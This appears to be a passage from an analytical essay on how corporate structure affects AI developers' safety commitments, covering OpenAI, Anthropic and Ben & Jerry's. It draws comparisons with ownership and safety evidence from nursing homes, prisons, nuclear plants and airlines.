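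Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms earlier in 2026 was a harder test, because it angered a powerful customer. In both cases Anthropic's leaders accepted a loss that no law required. These decisions provide considerable evidence about the founders' motives but little about whether the Trust could restrain founders with different motives.

### Did employees' shares change OpenAI?

The Harvard Law Review chapter on amoral drift attributes OpenAI's record to who held its shares. Start-ups rarely have enough cash to match what scarce engineers could earn elsewhere, so they pay them partly in shares. Employees paid only a salary would rather avoid gambles that might bankrupt the company, because they could lose their jobs and would gain little from success. Shares give them a reason to want those gambles.

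OpenAI's employees stood to lose a lot of money in November 2023. They were hoping to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier that year. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors began to pull out of share purchases, and some considered valuing their stakes at zero. The sale went ahead after he returned.

The timing is consistent with the theory, but also with other explanations. The board gave employees few reasons for dismissing a popular leader, and even employees paid only a salary might have rebelled if their employer seemed about to collapse. Researchers would need to compare employees who held many shares with those who held few to separate these explanations, and the chapter doesn't have that data.

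It suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. But directors who had drifted from the mission could set easy goals, and a three-year share award would not discourage work whose dangers appear after ten years. Another idea is to fund salaries with bonds that the company needn't repay as long as it keeps to its public purpose, which would give shareholders a financial reason to respect that purpose. But few lenders are likely to offer billions of dollars on those terms.

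### Did the need for capital do it?

The law professor Roberto Tallarita gives a simpler explanation in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), which Fried and Reiter quote. He argued that because AI companies need so much cash, "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". Investors can influence a company without votes if it will soon have to ask them for more money.

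OpenAI's record supports Tallarita. It made its two largest concessions to investors, in 2019 and 2024, when it wanted more money than it could get on the old terms. Anthropic's record fits his view less well. It loosened its promise to pause less than two weeks after raising $30 billion, when it wasn't short of cash, and cited competition as the reason. Its delay in November fits better, since it had just raised more than $100 billion and wouldn't need investors' approval again for some time. If he is right, Anthropic's caution is most likely to weaken when that money runs low.

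Tallarita has also doubted that state attorneys general will enforce a nonprofit's purpose, because they are too busy and have too few staff. The 2025 settlement partly answers this doubt, since they did intervene when OpenAI made one large, public change that needed their consent. It will be much harder for them to watch thousands of smaller decisions over the following years.

Lévesque compares Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI, which has changed its legal form twice, and Anthropic, which combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. All three claim to build AI for humanity's benefit, but Lévesque finds that they put financial interest first when the two conflict. If a special legal form worked, the companies that have one should resist financial pressure better than Google. An earlier summary of the work (Lévesque 2026, in *Coming Soon*) adds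 that stock market listings increase the pressure.

This is too strong as a universal claim, because Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is hard to describe as motivated by profit. The training delay, which Anthropic announced 11 days after Lévesque's report appeared, is another possible exception. The summary's more modest claim, that corporate structure alone doesn't force companies to keep their promises, is consistent with both examples, because Anthropic's leaders chose to act and nobody has shown that its structure made them do so.

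### Guardians who do too much

These explanations all assume that mission guardians are too weak. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians can also do too much, because nobody can dismiss them, or reward them for pursuing the mission well. Guardians may then hurt investors and defeat their own purpose, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to leave its social mission and brand image to an independent board. Nine of the 11 board members chose their own colleagues and successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the finances and operations.

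For two decades Unilever and the board of Ben & Jerry's kept their disputes private. According to the board, it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a Vermont factory that supported the local economy. Then in July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever shares in response, and the licensee sued. In 2022 Unilever settled by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names, so the board could no longer end sales in the territories as it had wanted.

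Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees by early 2026. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

This is a vivid failure, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value, roughly 6%, around the time of the announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results and warned about the cost of raw materials. The directors didn't fail completely either, since Unilever promised in a later settlement to give $5 million to human rights groups and buy regularly from Palestinian almond farmers. Readers should also know that Fried has been an expert witness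 in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

Fried and Reiter see the same two problems at OpenAI, where the board nearly destroyed the investors' stakes, Altman came back stronger, and some of the researchers most concerned with safety later left. But those departures may not have made the world less safe, since Sutskever started his own company and Leike continued his safety research at Anthropic. And the board's duty was to humanity rather than investors, so a loss to investors doesn't by itself show that the board failed.

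Anthropic's design reduces the risk of this kind of conflict because shareholders can remove the trustees. The article from Taiwan, citing a person familiar with OpenAI's structure, reports that removing them took 85% of the votes before the listing. In February 2026 each of the seven founders owned a little under 2% of the company, or about 13% together. If votes matched shares, the founders needed only about 2% more to block a removal. The trustees were therefore fairly safe from outside investors, but only as long as the founders supported them.

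Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much good, because less careful rivals will take the business those companies turn down. Gans's model leads to a similar conclusion.

### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

Some companies have prospered for decades under a charity's control. The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of the votes at the Hershey chocolate company and uses its income to run a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors of the Danish drug maker and funds medical research.

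Investors in Hershey and Novo Nordisk have much less to fear than OpenAI's investors, because the charities that control those two companies need them to make money. A Hershey trustee who gave up profit to make people eat less chocolate would be failing the pupils of the school that the trust funds. OpenAI's Foundation, however, may have to stop a profitable product to fulfil its purpose. As Fried and Reiter point out, OpenAI's investors therefore can't take reassurance from Hershey and Novo Nordisk.

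Charity-owned businesses offer the public little reassurance. They show that a charity can own a successful business for a long time, but not that it will give up much of its income to protect strangers. The OpenAI Foundation, which has a 26% stake in OpenAI, could come to resemble the Hershey Trust if its directors start to judge the business mainly by how much money it can provide for grants.

### How much can three companies prove?

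Fried and Reiter find a sharp conflict between guardians and investors at three companies. At two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, investors could not remove the guardians, and both arrangements broke down. Two failures are weak evidence that most such arrangements fail, because even if only half did, there would be a one-in-four chance that both of these would fail.

Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its crisis and OpenAI went four, which makes two breakdowns in 25 combined years, or about 8% a year. At that rate, a company would have roughly a three in four chance of getting through three and a half years without a breakdown, and Anthropic has had its Trust for about that long. We would therefore expect Anthropic to have avoided a breakdown so far even if the shareholders' power to remove the trustees made no difference.

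Years without public conflict are also hard to interpret. Guardians may have persuaded managers to drop a dangerous plan, or they may have given way to avoid a fight, and outsiders may see no sign of either. Ben & Jerry's directors did some of each for two decades, and most of what outsiders know about this comes from the lawsuits that followed.

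## What other industries show about ownership and safety

Three companies with mission guardians are too few to show whether pursuing profit usually makes an organisation careless. Nursing homes, prisons, nuclear plants and airlines offer many more cases, and some of them changed owners while officials were recording deaths and accidents. No industry closely resembles frontier AI, so the reasons ownership mattered in each are more useful than a count of which kind of owner did better.

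### When an owner cuts too much

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private contractor. The choice matters because a contract can't cover everything. If it could, the government could demand the same service from a contractor as from its own employees. A prison contract can fix the number of meals a day, but it can't list every situation in which a guard may use force.

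In a simplified version of the model, a manager can make two kinds of change. One saves an amount c but lowers quality by b. The other improves quality by an amount worth β after its own costs. Each takes effort that the manager values at w.

A private contractor needs nobody's permission to cut costs and keeps the whole saving. To profit from an improvement, the contractor must persuade the government to pay more, and the two split the gain equally. A public employee needs permission for both changes and receives a fraction λ/2 of the net gain. λ is 1 if only that employee could carry out the idea, and lower if the government could partly manage without them. Then:

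- the contractor cuts costs when c > w, and improves quality when β/2 > w;
- the public employee cuts costs when λ(c − b)/2 > w, and improves quality when λβ/2 > w;
- society gains from the cut when c − b > w, and from the improvement when β > w.

Suppose shortening guards' training would save $10 million but cause $9 million of harm through violence, while a new education programme would be worth $6 million. Each change takes $2 million of effort, and λ is 0.5. The contractor makes both changes. The training cut leaves society $1 million worse off, and the programme leaves it $4 million better off. The public employee makes neither change, because the rewards of $0.25 million for the cut and $1.5 million for the programme are less than the effort each takes.

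| Change to the example | Society's gain with a contractor | Society's gain with a public employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $3 million | $0 |
| The training cut does only $3 million of harm | $9 million | $0 |
| The education programme is worth only $3 million | −$1 million | $0 |
| Nobody could replace the public employee (λ = 1) | $3 million | $4 million |

Private ownership works better when cutting costs does little harm to quality, or when there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives to innovate. Public ownership works better when the harm from cuts nearly equals the savings, provided that innovation matters little or public employees have good reasons to pursue it.

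Hart and colleagues conclude that companies should collect rubbish and build weapons, since a government can test a weapon against a precise specification. But they would keep the armed forces public. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it might have to wait for a private army to break its contract before acting, which could be too late.

Innovation in frontier AI is extremely valuable, which favours private developers. But a developer can save money by skipping safety work that no rule covers, and the harm could be many times the saving. Hart and colleagues exclude harm that large from their main analysis, and including it would strengthen the case for public ownership. They also point out that regulation works like an incomplete contract, so a regulated private developer still has a reason to economise on whatever the regulator overlooked.

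The basic model assumes that officials serve the public. A corrupt politician would privatise too much, because a valuable contract attracts larger bribes than a warden's job. A politician who rewards supporters with public jobs would privatise too little. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* attributes public managers' weak incentives to governments' greater willingness to keep funding them when they overspend.

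### Why a founder might give up the profits

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turns Hansmann's theory of contract failure into a formal model and shows that a selfish founder can have a reason to choose a nonprofit. Buyers who fear that a company will cheat them pay less, so a founder can gain by making cheating less tempting.

Suppose proper care costs a nursery $100 a day for each child and poor care costs $60. Giving poor care troubles the founder as much as losing $20. Parents would pay $150 for proper care and $90 for poor care, but they pay in advance and couldn't prove in court which they got. A founder who keeps the profits will give poor care, because the $40 saved outweighs the $20 of guilt. Parents expect this and pay only $90, which leaves the founder $10 better off after subtracting the $60 cost and the $20 of guilt.

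The founder of a nonprofit can take the surplus only as perks, worth perhaps 40 cents to the founder for each dollar spent. Skimping would bring perks worth $16, less than the $20 the founder would give up to avoid the guilt. Parents can therefore trust the nursery and pay $150. The $50 surplus then buys perks worth $20 to the founder, twice what the for-profit owner gets.

The advantage disappears if the business becomes very profitable. If both prices rose by $100, the for-profit owner would end up with $110 and the nonprofit's founder with $60. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that highly profitable firms are unlikely to be nonprofits. The nonprofit form reassures buyers only if the founder can't convert the organisation later and keep the profits. OpenAI's history fits both points, although its need for capital explains its conversion at least as well.

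In the model, as in Hansmann's theory, a selfish founder has no reason to reassure people who aren't customers, such as most potential victims of an AI accident.

### Nursing homes

Nursing homes are a good place to look for the harm these theories predict, because many residents can't judge their own care or easily move to another home. Sedatives are a cheap way to keep residents quiet, and Glaeser and Shleifer cite evidence that for-profit homes gave patients more of them than nonprofit homes did.

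The best-known recent evidence concerns private equity firms, which buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them. The analysis covered 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

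A simple before-and-after comparison with other homes showed that deaths during the stay or the next 90 days rose by about 2% after a purchase. But the new owners also took in healthier patients, which could hide a decline in care. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues relied on patients' tendency to choose a home nearby. Where patients live affects their chance of entering a private equity home but should have little to do with how ill they are. This method gave an increase of 11%. Roughly 15% of patients died in the period, so that means one to two more deaths per 100 patients.

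Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a purchase, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. The homes hired more registered nurses, and the sickest patients fared no worse. The additional deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients, who depend more on the assistants.

Every home in the study was for-profit, which is its main limitation for comparing profit with its alternatives. It shows what happened when the pressure for quick returns increased, not what would happen if a charity took over. Private equity firms also chose which homes to buy, so the results may not apply to the rest. Other researchers have found less harm. A study of five chains in Ohio found little sign of worse care, and another found that private equity owners hired more nurses where homes competed strongly and fewer elsewhere.

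An early draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, estimated the toll at 20,150 lives over twelve years. People still quote this number, but the abstract of the 2023 revision leaves it out. The version Gupta and colleagues published in 2024 kept the 11% figure.

### Hospitals and prisons

Hospitals allow a direct comparison of for-profit and nonprofit owners. In 2002 P. J. Devereaux and colleagues combined 15 studies covering about 38 million American patients. Adults had a 2% higher risk of death in private for-profit hospitals than in nonprofit ones. All the studies were observational, so differences between the patients could explain an effect that small. Karen Eggleston and colleagues reviewed 31 studies in 2008 and found that results depended on the data, period and region studied. At most, this evidence suggests that for-profit ownership may make hospitals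 slightly more dangerous.

The evidence from prisons is thinner. Hart and colleagues cite a 1995 Tennessee state report on one private prison and two public ones. Over 15 months the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at the public ones. The state thought differences in reporting might explain the gap and rated all three prisons highly. A survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico favoured the private one.

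In 2016 the US Justice Department's inspector general made a larger comparison, between 14 privately run federal prisons and 14 run by the government. Consistent with the Tennessee injuries, the private prisons had more safety and security incidents per prisoner in most of the categories examined. But they mainly held foreign citizens, so the two populations weren't the same.

One failure closely fits the model of an owner who cuts costs too far. In the 1990s the company ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, partly by planning to pay guards less than its competitor would. The contract specified what kind of workers ESMOR should hire, but the wording allowed it to hire former warehouse guards. ESMOR broke the contract by giving them too little training. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration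 service had officials on site but had done little to enforce the contract, so the failure was partly the government's.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

American nuclear plants provide the best-known evidence on the other side. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities with state-regulated prices sold about half the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity on the open market. Critics expected the new owners to neglect safety.

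*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had earlier found that the sold reactors also produced about 10 percentage points more of their potential output.

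Hausman suggests that safety and profit went together because a reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $30 a megawatt-hour above its running costs loses $720,000 each day it is idle. Under the old rules, a utility could pass many of its costs on to customers, so an avoidable shutdown cost it less.

Later work has weakened the claim that safety improved. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant in data from before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The sales may have made little difference, but neither analysis supports the critics' prediction that safety would get worse.

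The improvement in output may not be universal either. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied almost all the world's nuclear plants and found that opening electricity markets was associated with much better reliability in the United States and Canada, but with little or no improvement elsewhere. If profit alone explained the gains, we would expect to see them in more places.

All these studies count minor events because major accidents are too rare to compare. The two worst nuclear power plant accidents happened under different kinds of owner. The Soviet state ran Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986. Tokyo Electric Power, a company with private shareholders, ran Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011. The company's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for more study before strengthening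 the defences.

### Airlines under financial pressure

The evidence from airlines is more about financial pressure than ownership. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher in one year was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant about 3.2 accidents per million flights instead of 3.4.

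Good management might explain both an airline's profits and its safety. To check this, Rose compared each airline with itself over time, and the link between profits and safety became stronger. The main weakness is that accidents are so rare that the basic estimate is only borderline significant. The effect was strongest for small airlines, and large ones showed no clear effect. Large airlines may have found it easier to borrow in a bad year, or inspectors may have left them less room to cut back on safety.

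*Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (Khadivar, Murphy and Walker, 2024) found a similar pattern among 372 airlines in 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. Profitable airlines had fewer accidents, as did those with qualified directors and stable leadership.

Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found, according to his university, BYU, that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. The chance of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that profits were above or below the target. An airline just short of its target can reach it by trimming a little from maintenance or training, but small cuts won't be enough for one that is far behind. If he is right, a listed AI company would be under most pressure to skimp on safety when it was about to narrowly miss the results it had promised investors, and a large loss wouldn't necessarily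 make it careless.

### When the government owned the plants

The Atomic Energy Commission, which misled people living downwind of its Nevada tests, also owned the factories that produced material for nuclear weapons. In December 1949 its plant at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in an experiment on detecting Soviet plants. Nearby residents learned of it only in 1986, when the Department of Energy, which had taken over the plant, published documents. A uranium plant at Fernald, in Ohio, contaminated the air and local wells for decades, and in 1989 the department agreed to pay the plant's neighbours $78 million.

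Private contractors ran the US nuclear weapons plants day to day, so the plants are not a pure test of public ownership. But the government set the production targets and usually reimbursed the contractors' costs, which gave them little reason to save money on safety. Urgency and secrecy caused more of the damage than cost-cutting did. The Department of Energy also supervised its own nuclear safety, and until it lost a court case in 1984 it argued that the federal hazardous waste law did not apply to its weapons plants. American taxpayers now face a cleanup bill of several hundred billion dollars.

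The weapons plants are an extreme case, but ordinary public bodies also break safety rules. In 2016, David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones violated clean air and drinking water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. Some of the difference may come from older equipment or poorer customers, but regulators may also find it awkward to fine a city because its taxpayers would have to pay.

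### What decided the outcome, and how AI compares

Neither type of owner was reliably safer. Four other features seem to explain safety better: whether buyers could see poor safety, whether an inspector could stop it, whether the owner lost much from a failure, and whether buyers could switch sellers next time. The table scores each industry on these features. AI's everyday faults, such as bad code or offensive answers, have a separate row because they differ so much from its catastrophic risks.

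| Case | Buyers can see poor safety | Strong inspectors | Owner loses a lot | Repeat buyers with a choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nursing homes | Seldom | Seldom close a home | Seldom | Few |
| Private prisons | Government could | Weak at ESMOR | Sometimes | Government, at contract renewal |
| Nuclear power | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but safety doesn't affect the product |
| Airlines | Only after accidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
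| Government weapons plants | Secrecy hid it | Almost none from outside | No | No |
| AI, everyday faults | Often | Few | Sometimes | Yes |
| AI, catastrophic risks | No | Not yet | Yes, but much less than the public | Yes, but too late to help |

Six industries are too few to show which feature matters most, especially since the features tend to occur together. Nuclear power is informative because its buyers don't push owners to be safe. They get the same electricity from a careless reactor as from a careful one, so the pressure on the owner must come from inspectors and the cost of shutdowns. That is encouraging for AI, whose customers can't see the most serious dangers either.

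A nuclear accident can cost the owner a great deal even when it harms few outsiders. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial operation for three months, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. American law limits what the owner must pay to outsiders. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the compulsory coverage for damage outside the plant at about $660 million at the time. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, considers the limit instrumental in creating the industry. An accident could do less direct damage to an AI developer than to a reactor's owner. If somebody used the developer's model to make a weapon, its data centres would be undamaged, and it could keep selling the model unless a court, a regulator or its customers stopped it.

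Inspectors make up for limited liability by making small failures expensive. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Nobody had been hurt, but the plant stayed shut for about two years. A reactor that loses $720,000 a day while idle would lose more than $500 million in that time. Hausman therefore warns that her result might not hold under weaker regulation, or at a plant that was about to close and had few future profits to protect.

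The same power would change the calculation for an AI developer. Suppose the company from the earlier examples, which gains $1.6 billion by releasing a model without further testing, has $60 billion in annual revenue and keeps half of it after running costs. Suspending all its sales for 30 days would cost it about $2.5 billion, so it would do the test if it thought the chance of a suspension was above 65%. With a 90-day suspension, that threshold would fall to 22%. But a suspension would also harm the company's customers, so the company might not believe the regulator would impose one if hospitals and banks depended on the model.

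Stricter scrutiny before a nuclear plant opens may also improve safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors with longer licensing reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, after allowing for many other differences. The longer reviews may have improved the plants or made their owners more careful.

Monitoring a company seems to achieve less when the monitor has no power to stop it. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear* studied French nuclear plants monitored by local commissions. It found that managers became better at declaring incidents, but it found no significant increase in safety care. The American state laws on frontier AI could have a similar result, because they rely mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.
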